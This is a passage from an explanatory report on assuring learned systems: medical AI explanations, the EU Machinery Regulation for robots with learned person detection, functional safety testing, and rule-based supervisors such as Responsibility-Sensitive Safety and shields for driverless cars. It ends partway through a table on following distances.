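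One of Chapagai and colleagues' networks caught 42.4% of oedema cases (fluid in the lungs), but only 0.8% after it was moved to Stanford. A hospital could discover such a drop by testing the network on a modest set of correctly labelled images. It might never discover the drop from heat maps, because a doctor has no reason to look at one when the network misses a finding.

In *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, also from 2021, Boris Babic and colleagues similarly criticize explanations that come from a second, simpler model that imitates the opaque one. They consider the understanding these explanations provide illusory, because the opaque model still makes the decision. They want regulators to focus on whether a product is safe and effective, using clinical trials where necessary. On this view, a list of influential variables should not be enough to exempt the mammogram program,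 because the list would not be evidence that the program's recommendations are good.

Cynthia Rudin shares the distrust of post-hoc explanations but proposes a different remedy. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), she points out that a perfectly faithful explanation would make the original model unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and the user cannot tell which. She concludes that developers should build models that people can read from the start. Rudin also disputes the common belief, shared by McDermid and colleagues, that readable models are usually less accurate. She argues that the difference is often negligible when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age and test results.

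Her case is strongest for software that the Cures Act can exempt, because that software cannot analyse images and often works from such measurements. A risk score that adds points for a few known factors would let the doctor see how it actually reached its result, and it could be as accurate as a network. The case is harder to make for X-rays or long free-text records. Even IDx-DR, which has separate lesion detectors, is only partly readable. Doctors might also rely too much on a readable model. Jabbour's trial and the two language-model studies did not test one, so they do not show whether doctors would reject its mistakes more often.

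*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* argues that post-hoc explanations, though approximate, can help doctors understand how a system tends to behave and can make doctor and system more accurate together. The trials only partly support this in clinical practice.

The argument is more convincing for audit, a use that Ghassemi and colleagues also accept. Unlike a doctor, who has one patient and a few minutes, an engineer can examine thousands of explanations, form a suspicion and test it, as with the ventilator network that gave weight to age and gender. A hospital could also watch for changes in the average heat map. When Chapagai and colleagues moved one network to Stanford, its maps became less concentrated on the chest for five of the six findings they compared. The other network's maps became more concentrated overall. Such a change therefore does not show whether accuracy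 has fallen, but it is a good reason to check a sample of images.

An auditor needs access to the model, its data and a large number of past cases. The Cures Act requires only that clinicians can review the basis of a recommendation, and the FDA does not examine exempt software before it goes on sale. Unless the maker or the hospital organises an audit, only the doctors who use the software will check its reasons.

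## A robot that slows for people: the Machinery Regulation and learned detection

Unlike a doctor, who can reject a doubtful recommendation before anyone is harmed, a worker beside a robot arm has no time to overrule it, because the arm acts within a fraction of a second. Suppose that a camera in the packing cell films the floor, a neural network detects people in the images, and the arm slows or stops as somebody comes near.

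The main EU law on such a machine is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Machinery no longer falls directly under the AI Act's high-risk requirements. The Commission must add matching requirements to machinery law, but they need not apply before August 2028. For up to a year and a half, robot makers may therefore have only the Regulation's own clauses on learned safety functions to follow.

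Three of these clauses matter most for explanation. An outside body must assess learned safety components, the machine must record data on its safety decisions, and it must tell operators what it is going to do "and why". All three apply only to "self-evolving" behaviour or logic, which the Regulation does not define.

### Does a frozen detector evolve?

Annex I of the Regulation lists the products that need special assessment. Part A includes safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. The maker of a Part A product must involve a notified body, which may examine the technical file and a sample of the product, approve and monitor the maker's quality system, or check each unit. Industrial robots are not listed as a category, so the maker of an ordinary one assesses it alone and signs a declaration.

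Most makers train a detector before sale and then freeze it. *Die EU-Maschinenverordnung*, a presentation by Launer and Karrasch (2026) for the law firm Osborne Clarke, treats a system that no longer develops after training as outside the learned-system clauses. But in an article published by Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek argues that a frozen network still counts because its behaviour came from learning. Both sides have an interest in the answer, since the lawyers advise machine makers and Intertek sells AI assessments.

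The recitals in the European Union's adopted *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) explain the law's purpose, and they support both readings. Recital 54 justifies outside assessment by citing "data dependency, opacity, autonomy and connectivity", and a frozen network is as opaque and as dependent on its data as one that is still learning. Recital 55 exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving, and programmed only to execute certain automated functions". A frozen detector can no longer learn, but it is hard to call it programmed, because nobody wrote rules for recognizing a crouching person.

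The rest of the wording supports the narrow reading. The clause on risk assessment covers hazards from an "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and the clause on control systems mentions the machine's "learning phase". Both make most sense for a machine that changes after sale. If every use of machine learning counted, the drafters would probably not have needed the word "self-evolving". But the narrow reading lets a maker avoid the clauses by freezing an opaque model, even though the frozen model can still fail to detect a worker whose posture it never learned to recognise.

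Mücke and Hubert (2025) examined YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors, and concluded that a version trained once offline is not adaptive. Such a detector can therefore fall outside the Machinery Regulation's clauses on learned systems while still counting as AI under the AI Act, whose definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt after deployment.

Official guidance has not settled the matter. In April 2026 the Machinery Regulation Editorial Group, which is drafting the Commission's guide, reported a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions in its *Status report following Editorial Group meeting on 09.04.2026* (2026). The drafters still had not agreed in October. The four chapters released that month cover cybersecurity, seat restraints, vibration and overhead power lines, according to *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a running account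 by the software company IBF Solutions. Even the finished guide will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

For a camera system sold separately, the dispute may make little difference. Part B of Annex I lists protective devices "designed to detect the presence of persons", whether they learn or not. A maker may assess such a device itself only if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. According to the minutes in the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission said that a maker could not legally avoid outside assessment if the standards were late. At the same meeting, in April 2025, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. Unless suitable standards appear, a separately sold learned detector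 will need assessment by a notified body on either reading.

The dispute matters more for a robot maker that builds its own detector into the arm. The Part B entry seems to cover only devices sold separately, while Part A expressly includes embedded systems. On the narrow reading, this maker could assess a frozen detector without an outside body. The detector might also fall outside the AI requirements due by 2028. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, these will cover systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act, a classification that depends on whether the product needs outside assessment. The Commission could prevent both outcomes by stating in Annex I that a frozen model counts.

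Robots that keep learning after delivery are harder to assess. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey of self-improving robots, points out that safety standards assume behaviour is fixed before deployment. An assessor would have to approve a process that produces new behaviour, and there is no agreed way to audit a change afterwards. The Regulation does forbid the machine and its operators from altering settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard. An arm could learn faster packing movements, but its maker would have to prevent that learning from changing the detector or the speed limits.

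### A reason for the operator and a record for the authority

The duties relevant to explanation differ in which machines they cover and who receives the information:

| Duty | Which machines | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| Communicate planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why" | Self-evolving, "where relevant" | Operators |
| Record data on safety-related decisions and keep it for one year | Self-evolving | A national authority, on reasoned request |
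| Log interventions and versions of safety software for five years | All | A national authority, on reasoned request |
| Supply the source code or logic of safety software | All | A national authority, if it needs this to check compliance |
| Describe the system's capabilities, limits, data and testing | Those whose safety depends on sensor data, "where appropriate" | Authorities and notified bodies, in the technical file |

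The duty to explain why the machine acts is limited. It appears in a list of ergonomic principles meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress, and the reason is only an example of what the machine might communicate. A display that reads "slowing: person within 1.6 metres" would probably satisfy it. The maker can generate that message from the distance rule without understanding how the network detects people.

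The duty also concerns planned actions. If the detector misses a worker, the arm's planned actions don't change, so the display shows nothing unusual. A lamp that lights whenever the system detects somebody would be more useful, because a worker who steps up and sees it unlit would know to step back. It would not help a worker whose back is turned. The duty may not cover a colleague who walks past, since "operator" means someone who installs, runs, adjusts, maintains, cleans, repairs or moves the machine.

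The recording clause does not specify which data the machine must keep. A maker could store time-stamped detections with their confidence scores and the speed commands that followed. Such a record would resemble the log in the Uber case and, like it, would not show why the detector missed a person. An investigator would need the model for that, and the five-year log of software versions identifies which model was running.

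The Regulation gives workers no access to these records. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, imagine a forklift whose learned braking system fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind some boxes. Neither the driver nor the safety representative has a record showing whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Machinery Regulation might ensure that such a record exists, but it requires makers to keep the data "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to an authority. An injured worker may be able to obtain the evidence in court. Launer and Karrasch note that, under the new product liability rules, a maker must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible.

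The source code clause suits written rules much better than networks. The Regulation defines source code as "unambiguous and understandable to humans", which fits the program that slows the arm at a given distance. A detector's program may be readable too, but its behaviour depends mostly on the numbers it learned in training. An authority would learn more from the required description of data, limits and testing than from the code. The description could show, for example, that the training images included almost nobody crouching. The duty to provide it also covers frozen detectors.

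Under another clause, errors in the control system's logic "shall not lead to hazardous situations". No learned detector could satisfy this literally. Where the state of the art makes an objective unattainable, however, the Regulation requires the maker to come as close as possible. Makers and notified bodies use technical standards to judge how close is enough.

### A distance rule that anyone can check

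ISO 10218:2025, the two-part safety standard for industrial robots, allows several ways for people and robots to share a space. One is to limit force and pressure so that contact does no harm. Another is separation monitoring, in which the robot keeps far enough from people to stop before they can touch it. The minimum distance is

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *d*ₛ + *a*

Here *v*ₕ is the speed of the person and *v*ᵣ the speed of the robot. The system needs a time *t*ᵣ to react, and the robot then takes a time *t*ₛ and a distance *d*ₛ to stop. The allowances, *a*, cover errors in the measured positions and how far a hand or foot can reach into the zone before the sensor detects it.

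Suppose the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the robot moves towards her at 1.0 m/s. The system takes 0.2 seconds to react, and the robot then takes another 0.4 seconds to stop, travelling 0.2 metres as it does. The allowances total 0.2 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × (0.2 + 0.4) | 0.96 |
| Robot moves before it starts to brake | 1.0 × 0.2 | 0.20 |
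| Robot brakes | | 0.20 |
| Allowances | | 0.20 |
| Total | | 1.56 |

The robot must therefore start responding while the person is still at least 1.56 metres away, but it can slow down instead of stopping. If it slows to 0.25 m/s, and can then stop in 0.1 seconds over 0.02 metres, the same formula gives only 0.75 metres. An arm can so slow down in steps and keep working while somebody passes.

An inspector can measure every number in this rule and check the sum by hand, and a worker can understand it. But the rule relies on the network to locate the person. If the network fails to detect her for half a second as she comes out from behind a pallet, she and the robot can move 1.3 metres closer in that time. Only 0.26 metres remain when the system starts to react, and stopping takes 1.36 metres even without the allowances. The arm would still be moving when they met, even though its software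 had applied the distance rule correctly.

### Three million hours without a failure

Since a worker's safety depends on separation monitoring, the controls that perform it must be reliable. IEC 61508 is the general standard on functional safety, and ISO 13849 applies similar ideas to machine controls. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) describes the method behind such standards. Engineers rate the risk, convert the rating into a required level of integrity, and choose measures to suit. Under ISO 13849, the rating depends on how serious the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. A fast arm that people often approach but can usually dodge requires performance level d, the second highest of five.

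A performance level expresses how often a safety function may fail dangerously, as *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) explains. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours. The formula used for driverless cars, *n* ≈ 3/*r*, gives the test time needed for 95% confidence:

3 ÷ (1 failure per 1,000,000 hours) = 3,000,000 hours

The testers must see no dangerous failure in all that time, which is about 340 years for one robot running continuously, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred robots. A single failure would raise the required total to about 4.7 million hours.

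Makers of conventional safety controls calculate the failure rate from data on components such as relays and processors, and from how the parts are connected, instead of running such tests. DGUV Test, the testing and certification system of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes a common arrangement with two channels. If one channel develops a fault, the other keeps people safe, and the machine goes into a safe state once it detects the fault. Software does not wear out, so engineers control its errors through careful specification, review and testing.

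A learned detector does not fit this method. Overlooking a crouching worker is a functional insufficiency, so component data cannot predict it, and a reviewer cannot find it by reading the network. The figure for level d was devised for hardware failures, but it is still a reasonable yardstick for perception errors, because the worker is hurt just as badly whether the camera broke or the network failed to recognise her.

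The amount of testing needed is easier to picture in approaches than in hours. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, a detector that catches 99.9% of them will miss someone about once every 100 hours. To stay below one miss per million hours, it must miss fewer than one approach in ten million, and confirming this takes about 30 million approaches without a miss. If the maker can show that only one miss in a hundred would lead to contact, because the arm is usually slow or pointing elsewhere, about 300,000 approaches without a miss would be enough to confirm fewer than one contact per million hours. That is expensive but feasible, provided that the test approaches resemble those in the factory.

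A second detector adds less protection if it tends to miss the same people as the first. Two networks that each miss one approach in 10,000 would both miss the same approach only once in 100 million if their errors were independent. But if engineers trained both on the same images, and those images contained few crouching people, both will tend to miss a crouching worker. The combined rate could then be close to one in 10,000. Engineers have much stronger reason to expect independent errors if the second sensor works on a different principle, as a laser scanner does.

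Standard test objects can also mislead. According to *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments*, an assessor typically reviews design documents or source code and then tests the machine, and several standards describe test pieces that stand in for a person. A cylinder the size of a leg is a fair test for a scanner that reacts to any solid object, but a network trained on photographs of people might ignore the cylinder and still detect every worker. It might also detect a mannequin but miss a man carrying a large box.

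Beckers (2025) concludes in *Einsatz von KI im Maschinenschutz*, an article in the German accident insurers' journal, that classical methods cannot provide a rigorous safety proof for AI. Very small changes in conditions can alter a network's decision, and nobody can test it in every situation that will arise. ISO 13849 and IEC 61508 still apply to such systems, but he thinks their methods carry over only in part. DGUV Test found no specific requirements for AI in either standard.

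### Which AI existing safety methods can cover

Beckers names ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, as the first document to address this gap. It is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It sorts AI in two ways, one of which is by use. At one extreme, the AI makes decisions within a safety function, and at the other it is so well separated that it cannot affect safety. AI tools that engineers use only during development fall in between, as does AI elsewhere in the machine that might indirectly interfere with safety.

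The other way of sorting depends on whether safety methods exist for the technology:

| Class | Can engineers show that it is safe? | Possible example in the packing cell |
|---|---|---|
| I | Yes, with existing functional safety standards | A short learned decision tree that a reviewer can check like ordinary code |
| II | Not with those standards alone, but they can identify further methods that would be enough | A person detector for one fixed, well-lit cell, with extensive tests and a second kind of sensor |
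| III | No, because nobody has identified a sufficient set of methods | A large model that controls the arm directly and responds to any spoken request |

The examples are illustrative, and choosing between the second and third classes is a matter of judgement. Like a safety case, the classification makes sense only for a stated use. The same detector might belong in Class II in an indoor cell, but that classification would be much harder to defend on a building site, where light, clothing and posture vary far more.

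The report considers explainability alongside the degree of automation, the complexity of the environment, resistance to malicious inputs and the maturity of the technology. Explainability matters most at the boundary of Class I, because reviewers can apply ordinary software methods only to a model they can follow. For a neural network in Class II, explanation is one of several sources of evidence and is useful mainly for choosing what to test.

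KAN (2021), the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, put more weight on explanation. It considered it essential for makers to be able to assess the risks of their own products, and warned that designers of complex learned systems often cannot explain a system's behaviour satisfactorily, even afterwards. The warning is justified when a maker does not know the conditions in which its detector fails, but careful tests can identify many of them, as the haze test did for the stop-sign detector.

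The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn the same classification into requirements for makers, which it can do because it is a technical specification and the report was not. It has separate parts for guidance and worked examples. Like other international specifications, it gives no legal presumption of conformity by itself. A notified body could still use it to structure its questions, and a worked example of a person detector would probably help more than another list of desirable properties.

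### Learned detection as an extra

Certified safety functions that depend on learned person detection appear rare. At the April 2025 meeting, the standards bodies' representative suggested that committees had not taken up AI because few machines seemed to use it for safety. The notified bodies had only just set up a working group on the subject. Beckers describes cameras that could stop a machine when they recognise a person, but he names no certified product and considers this use still difficult.

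Beckers recommends using AI for assistance functions in the meantime. German test bodies have a set of principles for these functions, GS-BAU-70, which is not specific to AI. An assistance function does not formally count towards the required risk reduction, so the machine must already be safe without it. The maker therefore doesn't need a rigorous safety proof for the network, but must still show that the function is reliable, that it creates no new hazards and that its limits are clear to operators. He adds that publicity about AI may lead people to expect too much of it. A worker used to the arm slowing early may step closer than she otherwise would.

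In the packing cell, a conventional laser scanner could stop the arm whenever anything enters the area around it. The learned camera would watch a wider area and slow the arm earlier when it recognises a person. If the network misses her, the scanner still stops the arm in time. The safety argument depends on the scanner, whose behaviour engineers can assess with established methods, so nobody has to explain the network to get the machine approved.

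This design loses much of the benefit of learned detection. A scanner cannot tell a worker from a trolley, so the arm also stops for trolleys, and every needless stop costs money. The factory would like the arm to keep moving when the camera detects only a trolley. But once the network can cancel a stop, the camera is part of the safety function, because a crouching worker could be injured if the network mistakes her for a trolley. The maker would then need the evidence that is not required for assistance functions.

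## Rules that can overrule a learned driver: Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and shields

The laser scanner in the packing cell can stop the arm regardless of what the learned camera reports, so nobody has to explain the camera's network. A driverless car can use the same idea, but it can't stop whenever something comes near, because something is always near on a busy road. The system supervising the learned driver needs a rule that separates ordinary traffic from danger.

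Supporters argue that, with such a supervisor in place, an assessor needs to understand only the supervisor's written rules, not the learned planner that proposes the car's actions. This argument is good when the planner makes a bad decision about a road user the car has detected, but much weaker when the car has not detected the road user, because the supervisor often depends on the same learned perception.

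### The Simplex design

Control engineers used a version of this approach before driverless cars. In the Simplex architecture, a high-performance controller that nobody can verify as safe runs the system, a simpler and safer controller stands by, and a monitor switches control between them. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers devised it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers while the systems were running. *GURU* (2026) traces its spread to aircraft flight control and spacecraft.

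The monitor must switch to the safe controller before the system is in danger, because after that even a perfect controller may be unable to bring it back to safety. The monitor must therefore determine in advance which situations the safe controller can still handle.

The design suits learned systems because verifying the network itself is hard. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues, 2026) notes that guarantees about networks often depend on simplified assumptions or take a lot of computing. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends Simplex as a complement to testing and verification, because completely verifying realistic learned systems is not yet possible.

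### The safe following distance

The best-known rules for supervising a driverless car come from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present them in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. It expresses five common-sense driving rules mathematically: don't run into the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, take care where you can't see, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

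RSS is meant to ensure that a car never causes a crash and that it makes up for the reasonable mistakes of others. It does not promise that the car will never be in a crash, which would require staying off the road. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway cannot escape if a neighbouring car swerves into it.

The rule for following another car starts from a bad case. The car in front brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The car behind needs some time to respond, and until then it may even be accelerating. It then brakes less hard than the car in front. The smallest gap that still prevents a collision is

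*d* = *v*₁*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*₁ − *v*₂² ÷ 2*b*₂

Here *v*₁ is the speed of the rear car and *v*₂ that of the front car, *ρ* is the response time, and *a* is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car will brake at *b*₁ or harder, and the front car will brake no harder than *b*₂. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response takes 0.5 seconds, and the rear car may accelerate at 3 m/s². The rear car brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car at up to 8 m/s².

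| Part of the formula | What happens | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|---|
| *v*₁*ρ* | The rear car drives on before it responds | 20 × 0.5 | 10.0 |
| ½*aρ*² | It gains extra distance by accelerating | ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 0.4 |
| (*v*₁ + *aρ*)² ÷ 2*b*₁ | It brakes to a stop from 21.5 m/s | 21.5² ÷ 8 | 57.8 |
| −*v*₂² ÷ 2*b*₂ | The front car also moves on while it stops | −(20² ÷ 16) | −25.0 |
| Total | | | 43.2 |

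The required gap is about 43 metres, or 2.2 seconds of driving. The formula resembles the separation rule for robots, except that it subtracts the distance the car in front travels before stopping.

As long as the gap is larger than this, the supervisor does not restrict the planner. Once the gap becomes too small, the supervisor limits the car's acceleration to 3 m/s² for the first half second and then makes it brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again. The proof that this prevents collisions starts with the car at a safe distance. Whenever the distance becomes unsafe, the required response prevents a collision until the distance is safe again or the car has stopped. The same reasoning then applies the next time the distance becomes unsafe. The proof assumes that the front car never brakes harder than 8 m/s² and never reverses.

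Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues extend the rule to sideways movement, oncoming traffic, junctions and pedestrians. On an ordinary road, two cars are in danger only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. The supervisor calculates a limit for each neighbour separately and applies the strictest one. This keeps the computation small, and the definitions ensure that the limits never conflict.

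### How a shield finds the permitted actions

Mobileye's engineers worked out their rules by hand. In shielding, an algorithm derives the permitted actions from a safety rule and a rough model of the surroundings. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, designed the method for programs that learn by trial and error. One of their examples is a program that learns to save energy by opening and closing the inflow valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The method has four steps:

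1. Engineers write the safety rule in formal logic. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.
2. They describe the surroundings roughly. Up to one litre a second flows out, and an open valve lets in between one and two.
3. An algorithm treats the problem as a game between the controller and the surroundings. It finds every state from which the controller can obey the rule for ever, whatever the surroundings do within the limits of the model.
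4. While the system runs, the shield permits only actions that keep it within those states. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

For the tank, the shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, because the level must stay below 100 and three seconds at two litres a second could add six litres. It also keeps the valve open until the tank holds at least four litres, because three litres could drain before the valve is allowed to open again. An engineer who wrote "close the valve when the tank is nearly full" might have missed both limits.

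Alshiekh and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated toy car that learned to drive around a block. The car with a shield never crashed and learned faster than the car without one, which was still hitting walls at the end of training. The shield needed no access to the network and took two seconds to compute.

They say the main drawback is that a shield needs a model. If the real inflow reached three litres a second, the shield could let the tank overflow even though its designers' proofs still held.

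### The assurance argument

The claim in a safety case built around a supervisor might be that the car will not cause any kind of collision that the rules cover. The argument would be that every command must pass the supervisor before it reaches the brakes or steering, and that the supervisor allows only actions that obey the rules. The evidence would include a mathematical proof, checks that the code matches the proof, and data on the car's brakes and perception. This argument does not refer to the planner's inner workings.

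Part of the proof exists. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) criticised Mobileye for not writing its rules in formal logic, which meant nobody could derive what followed from them. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formalised the rules for cars travelling one behind the other. It used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that no collisions occur in its model, then turned the model into Python code in a way that preserves the proof. Junctions and pedestrians are harder because the rules there depend on who has priority and where each road user is going.

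The proof still holds after the planner is retrained, because it doesn't depend on the planner. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues stress this advantage over test driving. Their target is one death per billion hours, a thousandth of the rate for human drivers. They estimate that demonstrating this would take 30 billion miles of driving, and another 30 billion after any change to the planning software. A maker with a verified supervisor could reasonably ask for a shorter version of the new assessment that the draft UN text on AI requires after retraining.

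Engineers can also assign their strictest safety requirements to the supervisor. ISO 26262 grades such requirements from A to D and lets a designer split one between two sufficiently independent components. The supervisor can then meet the full level D requirement while the planner needs only ordinary quality control. But the requirement also applies to everything the supervisor relies on. If a learned detector supplies the distance to the car in front, the detector is part of the safety function, just as the factory camera is once it can cancel a stop.

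Finally, every intervention comes with a reason, such as "braked: gap 38 m, required 43 m". This is a rationale in the sense of TS 6254, because the stated condition actually triggered the braking.

The assessor benefits most, since she can read the rules, dispute them and test them before approval. An investigator gets a reliable account of each intervention and can also establish when the supervisor failed to intervene. But the supervisor doesn't explain anything the planner does within the rules, which should be nearly all of the driving. A fallback user could read the message, though seldom in time to act on it. Someone injured in a crash could learn whether the car had kept its distance, which may help in a claim, but not why it drove as it did.

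### Supervisors in production cars

Mobileye presents RSS as part of its products' design. Its paper *Vision Zero* (2019) describes the model as a "safety seal" on the decisions of driverless cars. The paper also adapts the model to cars with human drivers, as a system that brakes before a situation becomes dangerous. The mathematical guarantee holds when everyone on the road follows the model, which human drivers don't always do.

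NVIDIA describes driving software in which an end-to-end model does the ordinary driving and a conventional stack runs beside it as a safeguard. This goes further than a rule about following distance, because the conventional stack can contain its own perception and planning. Assessors also have more to verify, since a complete conventional stack is much larger than the formula for *d*.

In either design, an assessor would want to know how often the supervisor steps in and how much of its perception it shares with the learned driver. If the supervisor intervenes every few minutes, rather than acting as a backup about once a month, it is doing much of the driving, and the assessor would have to judge its everyday behaviour as well.

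### When the supervisor gets the wrong picture

The Tempe crash shows how a sound rule can fail when it relies on the same perception as the driver it supervises. At the car's speed of 44 mph, and with the response time, acceleration and braking used above, an RSS supervisor would need about 66 metres to stop for a person crossing the road, so it should have begun to respond roughly 3.4 seconds before the impact. But at that moment Uber's software did not place the woman in the car's path, so a supervisor that relied on its predictions would not have braked.

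How often crashes happen this way is disputed. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated crashes of DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive, two end-to-end driving models that also list the objects they detect. In 95.9% of DiffusionDrive's collisions and 95.8% of SparseDrive's, the model had detected the other road user beforehand. If this held on real roads, most crashes would come from bad decisions about correctly detected traffic, and a supervisor could prevent many of them even if it relied on the planner's own perception.

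The definition of "detected" was generous, though, since the model only had to find the other road user at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres. Raising the threshold from 50% to 70% lowered DiffusionDrive's figure to 89.3%. At 20 m/s, a supervisor with the braking values used above needs the detection at 43 metres or more, which is outside that range.

A model can also detect a car and misjudge where it is. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) retrained SparseDrive to give position errors more weight where they mattered most to safety, and its collision rate fell by nearly 30%. Better perception therefore prevented a substantial share of crashes in a model that supposedly had few perception failures. In the following example, a two-metre error in the measured gap would be enough for the rear car to hit the front one at 4 m/s.

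Some experiments avoid this problem by giving the supervisor perfect information. *Causal Scene Narration* (2026) added a Simplex monitor to a learned driving model in a simulator. The fallback planner received the true positions of all other road users, which no real car has. In a submarine game used by Alshiekh and colleagues, the learner had only the image on the screen, but the shield took its inputs directly from the game's internal state. Such tests provide good evidence that the rules work, but very little evidence about how a real car would perform with poor sensor data, as in fog.

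The obvious remedy is to give the supervisor its own perception system. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent systems to detect every object. They calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to support a rate of one fatal error in a billion hours. The calculation multiplies the two systems' failure rates, so it holds only if their failures are unrelated. The same condition applies to a robot arm that uses two systems to detect people.

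That condition is hard to establish. *GURU* notes that in nuclear plants the main worry about digital controls is a software fault shared by every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs. Engineers have also designed supervisors for cars whose perception fails. Perception Simplex, a design described in a work cited in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), aims for verifiable collision avoidance despite faults in obstacle detection.

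### Shields that allow for mistaken perception

Another approach builds the error rate of perception into the shield. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a simulated robot that stood in for an aircraft following the centre line of a taxiway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from a camera image, and the method makes it return a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The shield permits an action only if it is safe in every state in the set.

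This generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway than a shield that relied on the network's single estimate. But a higher chosen probability means larger sets, and a large set may leave no action that is safe in all of its states, so the aircraft gets stuck. At 95% this happened rarely enough for the new shield to complete more runs than the other shield, but at higher levels it completed fewer.

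The 95% figure also depends on the aircraft meeting the same mix of situations as in the calibration data. The shield changes how the aircraft moves, which changes that mix. Scarbro and colleagues leave a guarantee for a whole journey with imperfect perception to future work.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, developed a shield that also uses earlier observations. Adapted to a car, their worked example goes like this. The shield starts with a probability of 40% to 60% that the lane is clear, and the detector now reports "clear". Test data show that it does so in 70% to 90% of cases when the lane is clear, and in 20% to 40% when it is not. In the least favourable combination, the probability that the lane is clear is now

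(0.4 × 0.7) ÷ (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 54%

The probability that the lane is clear ranges from 54% in the least favourable case to 87% in the most favourable. If changing lanes is safe only when the lane is clear, and engineers require a probability of at least 60%, the shield blocks the lane change because the lowest figure is below 60%. A shield that used a single figure from the middle of the range would allow it.

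Scarbro and Mangal ran each shield 200 times per setting. Each run could end in failure, in a stuck state or safely. These are the results on the taxiing task and on a task of avoiding obstacles on a grid, with each shield set to fail as rarely as it could:

| Task | What the shield uses | Failed | Stuck | Safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| Taxiing | History, with single probabilities | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
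| Taxiing | History, with ranges of probabilities | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacles | History, with single probabilities | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacles | History, with ranges of probabilities | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Allowing for a range of error rates prevented about 30% of failures on the taxiing task and more than half on the obstacle task. But the aircraft still left its safe limits in a quarter of runs that lasted only 20 steps. In the obstacle task, most of the runs saved from failure got stuck instead, as did many that would have ended safely.

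They also compared their method with the 2025 shield on the taxiing task, using that study's perception data. At its most cautious, the older shield failed in 12.5% of runs and got stuck in 85.5%. The new one failed in 32% and got stuck in 46%. None of these figures would be acceptable in a vehicle, though the tasks were deliberately difficult. The quality of perception made far more difference than the choice of shield. In a balancing task where each observation almost identified the true state, every shield that could run completed 97% to 99% of runs.

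The formal guarantee weakens as the number of steps grows. If each permitted action is safe with a probability of at least *β*, and the rest of the model is exact, the chance of staying safe for *H* steps is at least *β*ᴴ. With *β* at 0.95, the highest value Scarbro and Mangal tried, the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. A car that made ten decisions a second would take those steps in two seconds. The shield with ranges was also too slow to compute for tasks with 82 and 344 possible states, and a road scene has far more.

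When the supervisor can approve no action, an aircraft on a taxiway or a robot arm can halt and call for help. A car in the fast lane of a motorway does not have that option, so its designers need a fallback that is safe even then.

### Wrong braking values and lost progress

The formula for the following distance is exact, but it relies on guesses about other cars. If the front car brakes at 9 m/s² instead of the assumed 8, the rear car hits it at about 17 km/h, even though the supervisor has worked correctly. The rear car's own braking matters more. If worn tyres limit it to 3 m/s² instead of 4, it hits the front car at about 39 km/h.

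More cautious values reduce this risk at the expense of traffic. The next table uses the same example and assumes that every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the required gap:

| Assumption | Required gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Values used above | 43 m | 1,500 |
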